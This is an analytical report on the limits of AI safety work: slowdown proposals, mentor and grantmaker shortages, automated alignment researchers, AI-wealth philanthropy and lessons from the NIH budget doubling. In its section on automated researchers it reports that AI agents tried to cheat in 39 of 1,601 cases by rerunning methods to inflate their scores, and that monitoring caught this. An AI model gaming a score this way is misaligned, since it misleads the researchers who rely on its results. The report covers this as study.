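| Total time with three times the staff | 3 years | 5 years |
| Total time with unlimited staff | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |

Tripling the staff cuts the time needed for the shareable part of each programme to a third and leaves the rest unchanged. The mostly shareable programme then finishes a year before the dangerous systems arrive. The mostly sequential one finishes a year after they arrive, and no number of additional researchers could finish it in four years. If developers slowed down so that the dangerous systems arrived in six years instead of four, the present staff could finish either programme.

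Slowing down has much less advantage when researchers can divide all the work among themselves. A fifth year then adds as much research as increasing the staff by 25 percent for four years. The field's staff grew by roughly 40 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate it would add the extra 25 percent in less than a year. The case for slowing down as a substitute for growth therefore depends on how much of the important work is sequential, which nobody has estimated well. The case is stronger if researchers also have to wait for suitable models to study.

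### The case for an extra year or two

This is close to the argument Amodei made in September 2026. He had thought slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. He changed his mind after AI systems began to speed up the development of their successors and after the attack on Hugging Face. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities and they spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the other work he would use the time for, including interpretability, more testing and more careful operations at the companies.

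Amodei does not estimate how far the risk would fall, or how much research needs to be sequential. His argument does explain why a year of delay could be worth more now than in 2023, since researchers would be working with models that more closely resemble the dangerous ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, doubts that the delay would be enough. His *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) replies that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If the remaining problems would take ten years to solve, an extra year or two would only reduce the shortfall.

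A slowdown is also harder to arrange than a grant. Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits that companies in democratic countries agree on, and an agreement with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who can check what a company does but do not slow it down. Competitors would need an exemption from American antitrust law to agree on limits. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

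According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Anthropic has since postponed the start of training for its next model until January 2027, though it released two new frontier models in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause and proposes laws that would limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Delaying one company by a few weeks gives the field little extra time if the company's competitors continue, because one of them may then build the most capable system.

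A funder can try to slow AI development by paying for policy research, outside evaluators and ways to verify an agreement. The value of such a grant is how much it changes the chance of a slowdown, multiplied by the value of the time gained. The value of that time depends on the size of the field. In the mostly sequential programme, neither tripling the staff nor a one-year delay is enough alone. Together they succeed, because the larger staff needs five years and, with the delay, has five. In such a case, money for research and money for slowing AI development each make the other more valuable, provided that the field can find enough capable researchers.

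## Checking whether experienced researchers are the limit

The evidence, mostly from interviews with employers, suggests that the field has many able beginners but too few people with the experience to supervise them. Many people in the field make the broader claim that a shortage of people holds it back more than a shortage of money, and they doubt that it can find enough capable researchers quickly. Money can ease the shortage of supervisors, though this takes longer than hiring more beginners.

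### From "talent gaps" to a shortage of mentors

The claim began in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd recalls that around 2012 the movement had plenty of interested people but hardly any money. By August 2016 it was less clear which was scarcer. 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) asked 16 organisations how much each shortage held them back. In its 2018 survey of 37 leaders, *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism*, organisations rated their talent constraint at 2.8 out of 4 and their funding constraint at 1.5. They would typically have given up more than $1 million in donations to have the right senior person three years earlier. The sample included animal and global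 health charities as well as AI organisations. Yet many applicants could not get jobs at these organisations, and a commenter on *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018) called this the "talent paradox". In April 2019, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion and recommended naming the particular skills that each problem lacked. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* added that the shortage extended to policy, academia and companies. Since 2024, the most detailed evidence about AI safety has come from MATS, a fellowship that gives newcomers about ten weeks of mentored research.

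### What employers say they lack

MATS staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024). They wanted to test the common claim that the field's main limit was a lack of research leaders, and found it only partly true. The claim applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, and even those often needed people with management skills more than people with deep insights. The report divides researchers and those who support them into three kinds, though experienced people often fit more than one.

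| Kind | Main strength | Hiring from outside the field | Demand in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Develops new research directions by linking theory and experiments | Nearly impossible, because the skill comes from long study of AI safety | Low, except for people with a strong record |
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly and learns from the results | Possible, but often takes six months or more of extra training | Highest at AI companies and organisations with fewer than 10 staff |
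| Amplifier | Manages people and projects and communicates well | Easiest, because other industries train such people | Highest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff |

The low demand for Connectors may be misleading. A reader of the report compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Small organisations usually form around one Connector's ideas, so another Connector may be more useful as a founder than as an employee.

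Counting managers could understate their value. In the report's online discussion, an employee of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that management was the team's most important vacancy. A co-author of the report replied that hiring one manager makes room for 5 to 10 Iterators. About 18 months later, Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were still the "low hanging fruit" of field-building.

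In late 2025, John Teichman conducted another 23 interviews for MATS, with hiring managers, research leads and funders. He calls the result a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study". He concluded that technical organisations lacked senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore choose people who can already work on their own, and rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. Some large organisations, however, could have supervised more people but had internal caps on staff numbers.

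Both rounds of interviews found a shortage of people who could manage research. The main change concerned Connectors, whom few organisations wanted in 2024. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the experimental work. The reports do not show how far opinion moved, because neither gives the number of interviewees who held each view. MATS has also not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

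### More fellows than jobs

The number of beginners has risen quickly. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of sources gathered in April, finds that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Zurek still expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete a fellowship in 2026, about twice the number of staff counted across the whole field in 2025.

The 2026 fellows probably won't all find jobs in AI safety soon. MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If the 2026 fellows did equally well, 1,600 to 2,000 of them would join the field. At the recent growth rate of 40 percent a year, the field would add 440 people if it has 1,100 now, or 1,200 if it has 3,000. The number of people looking for work is lower than the number of fellows, because some attend several programmes and others return to university. But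 MATS is more prestigious than most fellowships, so its alumni probably find jobs more easily than others.

Fellowships for other kinds of work, such as operations, communications and management, are expected to train only about 300 people in 2026. The field is therefore training seven or eight researchers for every person it trains to run projects and organisations. This imbalance worsens the shortage of mentors, because a good manager can take over much of the work that limits how many juniors a senior researcher can supervise.

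Zurek reports that research managers are especially hard to find, even though they don't have to be great researchers. Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from any industry, but someone who runs a research programme usually has to know the field. Employers say they mostly have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who don't share their aims. Zurek also describes a shortage of grantmakers and, on weaker evidence, of founders. Zurek had been in the field for only four months and acknowledges relying heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving.

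### How supervision limits growth

In most jobs, a surplus of applicants lowers wages until employers hire more of them. That doesn't work well in AI safety, because junior researchers need supervision from senior researchers even if they work for free.

Fellowships can grow faster than jobs because they take less of experienced researchers' time. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort, so most mentors need to take only one or two people for about ten weeks. An employer who hires one of those fellows has to supervise them for much longer.

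In an invented example, a field has 100 senior researchers, each of whom supervises three juniors. After four years, a third of the juniors become seniors, which brings the number of seniors to 200. The other juniors leave or continue without supervising anyone, and every senior takes on three new juniors. If 400 people a year finish fellowships, 1,600 people compete for the first 300 junior places over those four years. Most of them don't get one, and every senior is fully occupied, so the field has both too many beginners and too few seniors.

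The growth rate follows from three numbers:

yearly growth = (1 + juniors per senior × share who become seniors)^(1 / years of training) − 1.

With three juniors, a share of one third and four years of training, the result is 2^(1/4) − 1, or 19 percent a year. These assumptions are all invented, and the next table shows the results of changing them.

| Case | Juniors per senior | Share who become seniors | Years of training | Seniors after 4 years | Seniors after 8 years | Yearly growth |
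|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 1/3 | 4 | 200 | 400 | 19% |
| Managers help each senior supervise twice as many | 6 | 1/3 | 4 | 300 | 900 | 32% |
| Seniors supervise twice as many, half as well | 6 | 1/6 | 4 | 200 | 400 | 19% |
| Juniors learn twice as fast | 3 | 1/3 | 2 | 400 | 1,600 | 41% |
| Each senior takes only one junior | 1 | 1/3 | 4 | 133 | 178 | 7% |
| 50 seniors join from outside at the start | 3 | 1/3 | 4 | 300 | 600 | 19%, starting from 150 |

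Taking on more juniors does not help if each one learns too little to become a supervisor. Hiring 50 seniors from outside makes the number of seniors in every later year 50% higher than it would otherwise have been, but does not change the growth rate.

If an organisation's staff grew at the AI safety field's recent rate while its seniors increased by only 19 percent a year, the number of staff per senior would nearly double in four years. It would then have to find experienced people elsewhere or supervise its juniors less closely, which could lower its standards.

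The training time is the least certain number. Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) describes several people who advanced quickly. Neel Nanda finished his first degree in 2020, and four years later MATS used him as an example of a strong Iterator. Marius Hobbhahn began AI safety research in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. But Hobbhahn had already started a doctorate in machine learning, and Bergal chose these examples because the people had succeeded, so four years may be too short for most beginners.

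### Whether money can buy experience

The number of experienced researchers in the field depends partly on pay. Leaders surveyed in 2018 valued having the right senior person three years earlier at more than $1 million, or over $300,000 a year. If an extra $300,000 a year each could attract 50 experienced people, it would cost $15 million a year, about 4 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone. Either the field has not fully tried raising pay, or pay is not the main obstacle.

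Some of these hires would just move people within the field, as when a non-profit recruits a mentor from Anthropic's safety team. Only hires from outside the field raise the total. MATS's 2024 interviews suggest that money could attract outside managers soon, and experimental researchers after some months of retraining, but very few Connectors.

Policy organisations can also hire people with experience that their own junior staff would take decades to gain. The governance specialists MATS interviewed said that many technically strong candidates do not understand how government works and cannot learn it from reading alone. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists Yvette Bourcicot, a senior fellow with more than two decades in national security and technology policy, who has helped run personnel policy for 1.4 million US Army soldiers and civilians.

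Funders can also produce more experienced researchers by recruiting beginners and waiting for them to gain experience. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving funds this kind of recruitment and training, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023 the team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Sixty percent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding among their top four influences. Bergal acknowledges that the funder ran the survey and found some participants through the programmes, which probably raised the figure. Still, the answers are good evidence that funded programmes have brought people into the field who might otherwise have done something else.

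Recruiting can only do so much because new people take years to become experienced enough to supervise others. The 2023 survey mostly recorded the effects of programmes from 2020 to 2022, and only some of the people those programmes recruited can supervise others now. If dangerous AI systems are four years away, a beginner recruited in 2026 might become a mentor just as they arrive. Recruiting also takes up the time of some of the experienced people who are already scarce. Bergal argues that many of the latest hires at large AI safety organisations would have more impact if they founded or joined organisations that recruit and train others, but each one who did so would leave a research or policy post to fill.

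### Whether hiring is too strict

Part of the shortage may come from the way organisations choose people. Zurek points out that even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well, and that reviewers facing thousands of applications have little time for each. Suppose the correlation between an applicant's score and later performance is 0.5, and both follow a normal distribution. A programme that accepts the top 3 percent by score would then reject about four fifths of the 3 percent who would perform best, although the people it accepts would still do much better than the average applicant.

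Some programmes leave places empty despite having many applicants. They may be right to do so if a weak fellow would take up a mentor's time. But with little effort, programmes could help some of the good applicants they reject find other opportunities. Zurek suggests that programmes share, with permission, the names of people who narrowly missed a place, so that another programme can interview them directly. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) offers template letters that direct rejected applicants to other opportunities.

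AI safety organisations would gain mentors sooner if they stopped rejecting experienced applicants from other fields than if they got better at selecting beginners. They may find these applicants' records hard to judge, and nobody has measured how many of the applicants could supervise research. The interviewees at MATS proposed four-week work trials, which would let an organisation assess four or five times as many candidates and see how well they work, though each candidate would produce less research than in a full fellowship. They also wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, because ordinary academic references praise almost everyone.

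### Who reports the shortage

Most of this evidence comes from organisations with something to gain from it. MATS trains researchers, and its 2025 study ends with an appeal for donations. Coefficient Giving funds MATS and many similar programmes, and the April review draws on both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

The finding is partly against the interests of MATS, however, which trains beginners and would benefit most if employers were short of them. The interviews suggest that employers cannot absorb the beginners they already have, which is a reason to doubt the value of another ordinary fellowship. MATS nevertheless plans to run three cohorts a year, according to its announcement for MATS (2026), and has added a track for founders and field-builders.

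The interviews also can't settle whether money is the limit, because existing employers know which vacancies they can't fill but know less about organisations that never started for lack of a grant. The 2024 report describes technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff as generally funding-constrained. One of its authors added that each line of research could probably use more than 100 additional Iterators, and that the main obstacle was a lack of managers, with a lack of money a smaller one. The evidence suggests that a shortage of experienced supervisors limits many medium-sized and large technical teams, while a shortage of money still limits some of the small ones.

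### Whether AI systems can do the work instead

All these calculations assume that people do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how much of it AI agents could do. They did the work in a fellowship at Anthropic, using agents that ran on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small AI models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and then received a score. A separate program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

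The agents' best methods reduced all ten kinds of behaviour. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

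The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from each result and try again, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck contributed to it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* highlights that on deception the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20 percent. But it also reports that the agents' best method performed only 20 percent better than the best human one.

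More surprisingly, agents did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a researcher's idea. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs of each kind. If experienced people contribute mainly by choosing promising ideas, this is evidence that agents can replace some of that contribution, at least on problems with a clear score.

Each agent also cost only about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing used for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. On this kind of problem, a funder can pay for more research without first finding more people.

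The saving depends on having a reliable score. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and a senior researcher who spent an hour judging each one would need 40 weeks of full-time work. Automatic tests made this unnecessary, but people had to choose and check the tests first. Many important problems have no such test, including how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors and how to detect failures that appear only after days of work. The agents also needed monitoring, which found that they had tried to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 cases, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

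The employers MATS interviewed before this study expected automation to increase demand for experience. They said senior engineers get more from AI tools because they notice and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and create work for others. They expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years. The August study supports the prediction about juniors, because running many small experiments is the kind of work Iterators do early in their careers. It is less clear that seniors will stay as valuable, since the agents did not benefit from researchers' ideas.

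Automation could therefore increase the amount of research and still worsen the shortage of mentors. If each senior worked with agents and only one junior, the number of seniors in the invented example would grow by 7 percent a year instead of 19. This slower growth would matter little if agents soon learned to choose problems and check their own work reliably. Otherwise, the field would still need people with that judgement and would have trained fewer of them.

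## Checking whether organisations and funders can spend more money well

The AI safety field took in far more money in 2026 than in any earlier year, largely because its biggest funder made much larger grants. The field probably couldn't spend several times that amount well in 2027, because doing so would take many new organisations, and there are few founders to start them and few grantmakers to find and assess them. Funders need to know how much more the field can spend well because rising share prices have made the founders and staff of AI companies very rich, and some of that wealth may soon reach the field.

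### What has to grow

The field's capacity to spend more money well has several parts, which grow at different speeds. Established organisations can expand if they can hire, but the shortage of mentors slows many of them. New organisations need founders. Both kinds depend on grantmakers, who have to investigate a proposal before a careful funder will pay for it.

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest thing to buy quickly. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers cost $4 an hour per agent, so running one agent without a break for a year costs about $35,000. A grant of $10 million would keep about 285 of them running for a year, not counting the compute for training the models they study. A laboratory could spend that money within a year without hiring anyone, but people would still have to choose the problems and judge any results that an automatic test can't score. It is therefore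 possible to spend a lot on compute, but each dollar achieves less once nobody has time to use the results.

### How the largest funder spent more

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, partly by making bigger grants. It says that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads.

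Coefficient Giving also made decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, wanted to set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million 12 days after first talking to him.

Finally, its grantmakers asked successful organisations to propose larger plans. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood Research received $36 million in November 2025. It received more than $70 million for two years in 2026. Epoch AI's $68 million for three years is more than double what the same funder gave it over the previous four, and will roughly triple its capacity. If the tripling takes all three years, Epoch AI will grow by 44 percent a year,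 close to the field's recent growth rate.

The grants to Resolution, Redwood, Epoch AI and Tsimerman total at least $308 million, nearly a third of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in the year. Grants this large help explain how it can commit so much when it describes staff time as its main limit. Investigating a $100 million grant does not take ten times as long as investigating a $10 million one, so the same staff can give out more money by making larger grants. This works only while there are organisations that can use such large grants.

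Resolution will be a test of that. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year, including compute, $160 million would pay for 80 researchers for four years, equal to 13 percent of the technical staff in the 2025 count of the field. If most of them come from other safety organisations, the grant will add much less research than its size suggests.

### Too few grantmakers and founders

Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. It often hires fewer people than planned, and in May 2026 it extended an application deadline because too few people had applied. It says that when it fails to hire a grantmaker, the money that person would have directed usually sits in an account for another year.

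This is hard to reconcile with the fact that several well-known safety organisations could probably each use another $10 million straight away. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder, hires temporary grantmakers who investigate applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. If those grants are good, a funder with more money and more experienced staff should be able to make similar ones.

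Coefficient Giving's staff give several reasons why a good organisation may still be short of money. It may want other donors, who are harder to find. Its additional plans may be worthwhile but fall below the funding bar. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for someone to investigate its renewal. More grantmakers would help with the delays but not with the other two problems. Some of the unmet need therefore comes from a shortage of independent donors, which new money could relieve quickly.

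Starting an organisation takes far more of a grantmaker's time than answering an application. The grantmaker has to identify a gap, outline a project that would fill it, find a founder and help the project start. Coefficient Giving received no good applications for many of the projects it wanted, including software that would make AI models harder to steal, tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in systems already in use, and ways to verify an international agreement on AI. It has therefore moved staff towards starting organisations, and closed an open call for proposals to free their time.

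More junior grantmakers would help only up to a point. Coefficient Giving has hired some people straight from university who directed large sums within 18 months, but it can take on only so many before it needs more managers. Research organisations have the same problem with junior researchers.

Coefficient Giving launched a public call for founders, with talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, and pitch days. Its recruitment page, *Project Tailwind*, states that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". We would expect a recruitment page to say this, but a funder that had plenty of good founders applying would have little reason to pay people to find more.

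Many of the people the AI safety field would like to recruit work at the leading AI companies, where leaving can mean giving up valuable shares. The windfall from selling shares could make leaving easier. Employees who have sold enough no longer need a high salary and may be more willing to start a non-profit, though nobody yet knows how many will.

### The money that may arrive

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to an Associated Press report on KSL. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, a pledge worth about $112 billion at that valuation. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the same pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge's value roughly tripled in eight months because the company's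 valuation rose, and it could fall as quickly.

Little of this money will be available immediately. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the co-founders' pledge has no timeline.

No one has promised most of this money to AI safety either. The co-founders pledged to give to charity in general, and employees can choose from many causes. Fortune (2026) describes a farm animal welfare campaign that raised $2.3 million and whose organisers held dinners for employees at AI companies. Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the debut price, into a public benefit fund. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* lists possible uses that include donations to non-profits and payments to communities that lose work to automation, but it does not mention AI safety among them. The fund may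 not pay for lobbying.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns 26 percent of OpenAI, is the other large source of funding. In March 2026, Observer put the stake at about $130 billion and reported that the foundation would spend at least $1 billion that year, up from $7.6 million in 2024. Any organisation would find it hard to choose grants well while increasing its spending 130-fold in two years.

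Most of that billion will go to other causes too. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion over an unspecified number of years to life sciences and "AI resilience" together. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the AI resilience programme, wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. But his *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas for the programme: biological threats, cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. The foundation says its model safety grants will support independent testing, industry standards and basic research, which the AI safety field also does. It announced that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined its board in September 2026, and he may argue for giving this work a larger share.

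Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith that AI wealth could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. That would increase the record $617.2 billion that Americans gave in 2025 by about 6.5 percent. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe projected the $40 billion from nearly $400 billion in charitable assets, assuming donors spend 10 percent of them each year.

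Both assumptions are uncertain, as Berger said in a July debate with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Reich points out that even wealthy people have typically given only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. Many use donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Private foundations must pay out only 5 percent a year. But Reich also thinks the projection could be far too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a strong reason to spend before then.

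The next table shows what $400 billion in assets could mean for AI safety. The 5 and 20 percent shares are invented.

| Share of assets spent each year | Spending on all causes | AI safety gets 5% | AI safety gets 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $6 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 5% | $20 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 10% | $40 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |

The lowest figure is a little less than what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The highest is about eight times what it expects to commit in 2026, and spending that much would require a very different field.

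Spending more money would also require more people to choose the grants. Reich says that rich donors in Silicon Valley want to be effective, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid employing many people, but can usually do only two of the three. He suggests they give through organisations such as Coefficient Giving, which has about 180 staff and is on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, about $11 million per employee. At the same ratio, giving away $40 billion a year would take about 3,600 people. Donors who follow Reich's advice will therefore increase demand for grantmakers, who are already scarce, although Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow his organisation's lead.

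Some safety organisations may also have to refuse money they could use. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has noted that Anthropic employees could become major donors to non-profits that might do these reviews. A reviewer that depends on such donations would struggle to convince people that it is independent, so money from the AI industry is less useful to groups that check the industry's work than to other safety groups.

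Relying on this wealth also ties safety budgets to the share prices of AI companies, as Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. A fall in prices is less of a problem if it happens because AI progress has stalled, since the danger would then be further away, but it is a serious problem if high interest rates or strong competition cause it while AI systems continue to improve.

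### What happened after FTX

The field has lost a large source of money before. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, intended to give away a fortune once estimated at more than $22 billion (Fortune, 2022). One of his charities, the FTX Future Fund, began work in February 2022, and its staff resigned on 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. By then Bankman-Fried and his associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations that worked on AI, though this included investments in companies such as Anthropic. Some university researchers never received the money the fund had promised them, while others tried to return grants before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters investigation.

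The collapse provides little evidence about whether organisations can spend more money well, because the fund lasted only nine months and fraud rather than poor grants caused the loss. But it does show the danger of hiring people or signing leases before promised money arrives. An organisation that had expanded only with money already in the bank could at least have paid its staff while it looked for other donors, unless it had to return the grant.

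Anthropic's shares are a safer source of funding. The company has a real product and real revenue, and Jeff Kaufman of the non-profit SecureBio argues that nobody would reclaim past donations even if the AI industry collapsed, because the employees earned their shares legitimately. A crash would still stop new grants. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. AI safety organisations have had little chance to apply this lesson, because a single funder still provides so much of the field's money.

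### The doubling of the NIH budget

A better test of fast growth is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that pays for most American academic research in medicine. Congress doubled its budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, then stopped raising it. The economists Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied the results in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* and published a shorter account, *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology.

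Some of the new money went to higher costs. Adjusted for the price of biomedical research, spending rose by 66 percent. The number of papers from American biomedical laboratories kept rising steadily, but not much faster than before. This is only weak evidence of waste, because important research can take many years to publish, and the economists admit they can't tell whether slower growth in spending would have produced more.

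The worst damage came after the growth ended. Adjusted for consumer prices, the NIH's budget was 6.6 percent lower in 2007 than in 2004. The table covers new applications for its main research grant.

| Year | Applications | Grants awarded | Success rate | Success rate at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | 18.7% |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | 7.9% |
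| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | 8.4% |

When the agency had less money to give, researchers applied more often because they feared having to close their laboratories. As a result, they spent more time writing proposals and reviewers had more to read.

Young researchers suffered most. During the doubling, laboratories hired many more postdocs, who work on temporary contracts after a doctorate, while the number of people leading laboratories barely changed. About three quarters of postdocs in the 1970s found academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected at most 20 to 30 percent of the additional postdocs of the 2000s to do so. Universities had expected the growth to last. The Association for Psychological Science's *NIH in the Budget Doldrums* describes record spending on new buildings, which universities financed in the hope of future grants. Ten years after the doubling, success rates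 were at historic lows. Pacific Standard's *How We’re Unintentionally Defunding the National Institutes of Health* attributes this to the failure to sustain the larger budget.

Part of the trouble was that multi-year grants commit money from future budgets. *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz, 2012) gives the example of an agency that has $10 billion a year and pays out four-year grants in equal yearly instalments. In a normal year, $7.5 billion goes to grants it has already made and $2.5 billion to new ones. If its budget rises to $12.5 billion for one year, new grants double to $5 billion. When the budget returns to $10 billion the next year, earlier grants take up all of it, leaving nothing for new ones. More generally, a change of *X* percent in a steady budget changes the money for new grants by *X* percent times the average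 length of a grant in years.

A budget that stops growing can cause the same trouble, even if it doesn't fall. In Larson and colleagues' model of the doubling, with equal increases each year, money for new grants rises by 80 percent in the first year and falls by 31 percent in the first year after the budget stops growing. They conclude that governments should plan increases and the length of grants together, not that they should avoid large increases.

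AI safety funders could face a similar problem when grants come up for renewal. Suppose the grants Coefficient Giving makes in 2026 last two years on average, and its AI safety budget stays at $1 billion a year. Renewing those grants at the same size in 2028 would take the whole budget, leaving nothing for new organisations or for the growing number of people who finish fellowships.

The comparison has limits. The NIH was already the dominant employer and funder in a mature field, so it had few experienced people left to hire, while AI safety organisations can recruit from a much larger software industry. But the NIH budget grew by only about 15 percent a year, whereas Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments doubled in 2025 and may nearly triple in 2026.

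### Signs that money is outrunning capacity

If the field had more money than it could use well, several things should be visible.

| Sign | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Money waits because nobody has time to investigate grants | Yes, according to Coefficient Giving |
| Funders can't fill jobs or find founders | Yes, according to Coefficient Giving |
| A few grantees receive much of the new money | Yes: at least $308 million in four grants |
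| Funders accept proposals they would once have refused | Unclear: Coefficient Giving still refuses good ones |
| Pay rises faster than the number of staff | Unclear: Coefficient Giving encourages higher pay, but there is no field-wide data |
| Grantees hold cash that they can't spend | Unknown |

The clear signs point more to a shortage of people who can choose grants and start projects than to a shortage of useful things for grantees to buy. The concentration of money could mean either that funders have run out of other good options or that they have found a few excellent ones. Evidence on the last two signs would be more informative, and a funder could collect it by asking grantees each year for their cash reserves, pay and staff numbers.

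Coefficient Giving replies that low capacity is a reason to give early, since organisations take time to expand. Charities in other fields are also building capacity early. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has invested in a supply of mobile phones so that it can reach many more recipients if donations rise. The equivalent in AI safety would be to train managers and grantmakers before the new donors arrive.

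Freeman and Van Reenen recommend gradual growth instead, because the cost of expanding rises faster than the size of the expansion. They argue that opening five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one. Suppose an organisation does $10 million of work a year and wants to do $50 million. If growing by $10 million costs it $2 million in disruption, and that cost rises with the square of the growth, then growing by $40 million at once costs $32 million. How much this matters depends on how much time the field has.

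| | Grows at once | Grows over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Work done in four years | $200 million | $140 million |
| Cost of disruption | $32 million | $8 million |
| Total cost per dollar of work | $1.16 | $1.06 |
| Work done in twenty years | $1 billion | $940 million |

Gradual growth makes work about 9 percent cheaper, but if dangerous AI systems are four years away, it also means 30 percent less work gets done before they arrive. If they are twenty years away, the loss is only 6 percent. So advice to grow gradually, which suits medical research, may be wrong for a field that expects to have only a few years, provided that the organisation can still hire good people when it grows faster.

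Early growth is riskier if the later money never comes. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that each research grant include a sum the institution must save to support its researchers when budgets stop growing. An AI safety funder could similarly pay for six or twelve months of reserves with each large expansion. This would use some of the money available now but would give staff time to find other support if AI share prices fell.

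## Checking whether fast growth lowers the quality of the work

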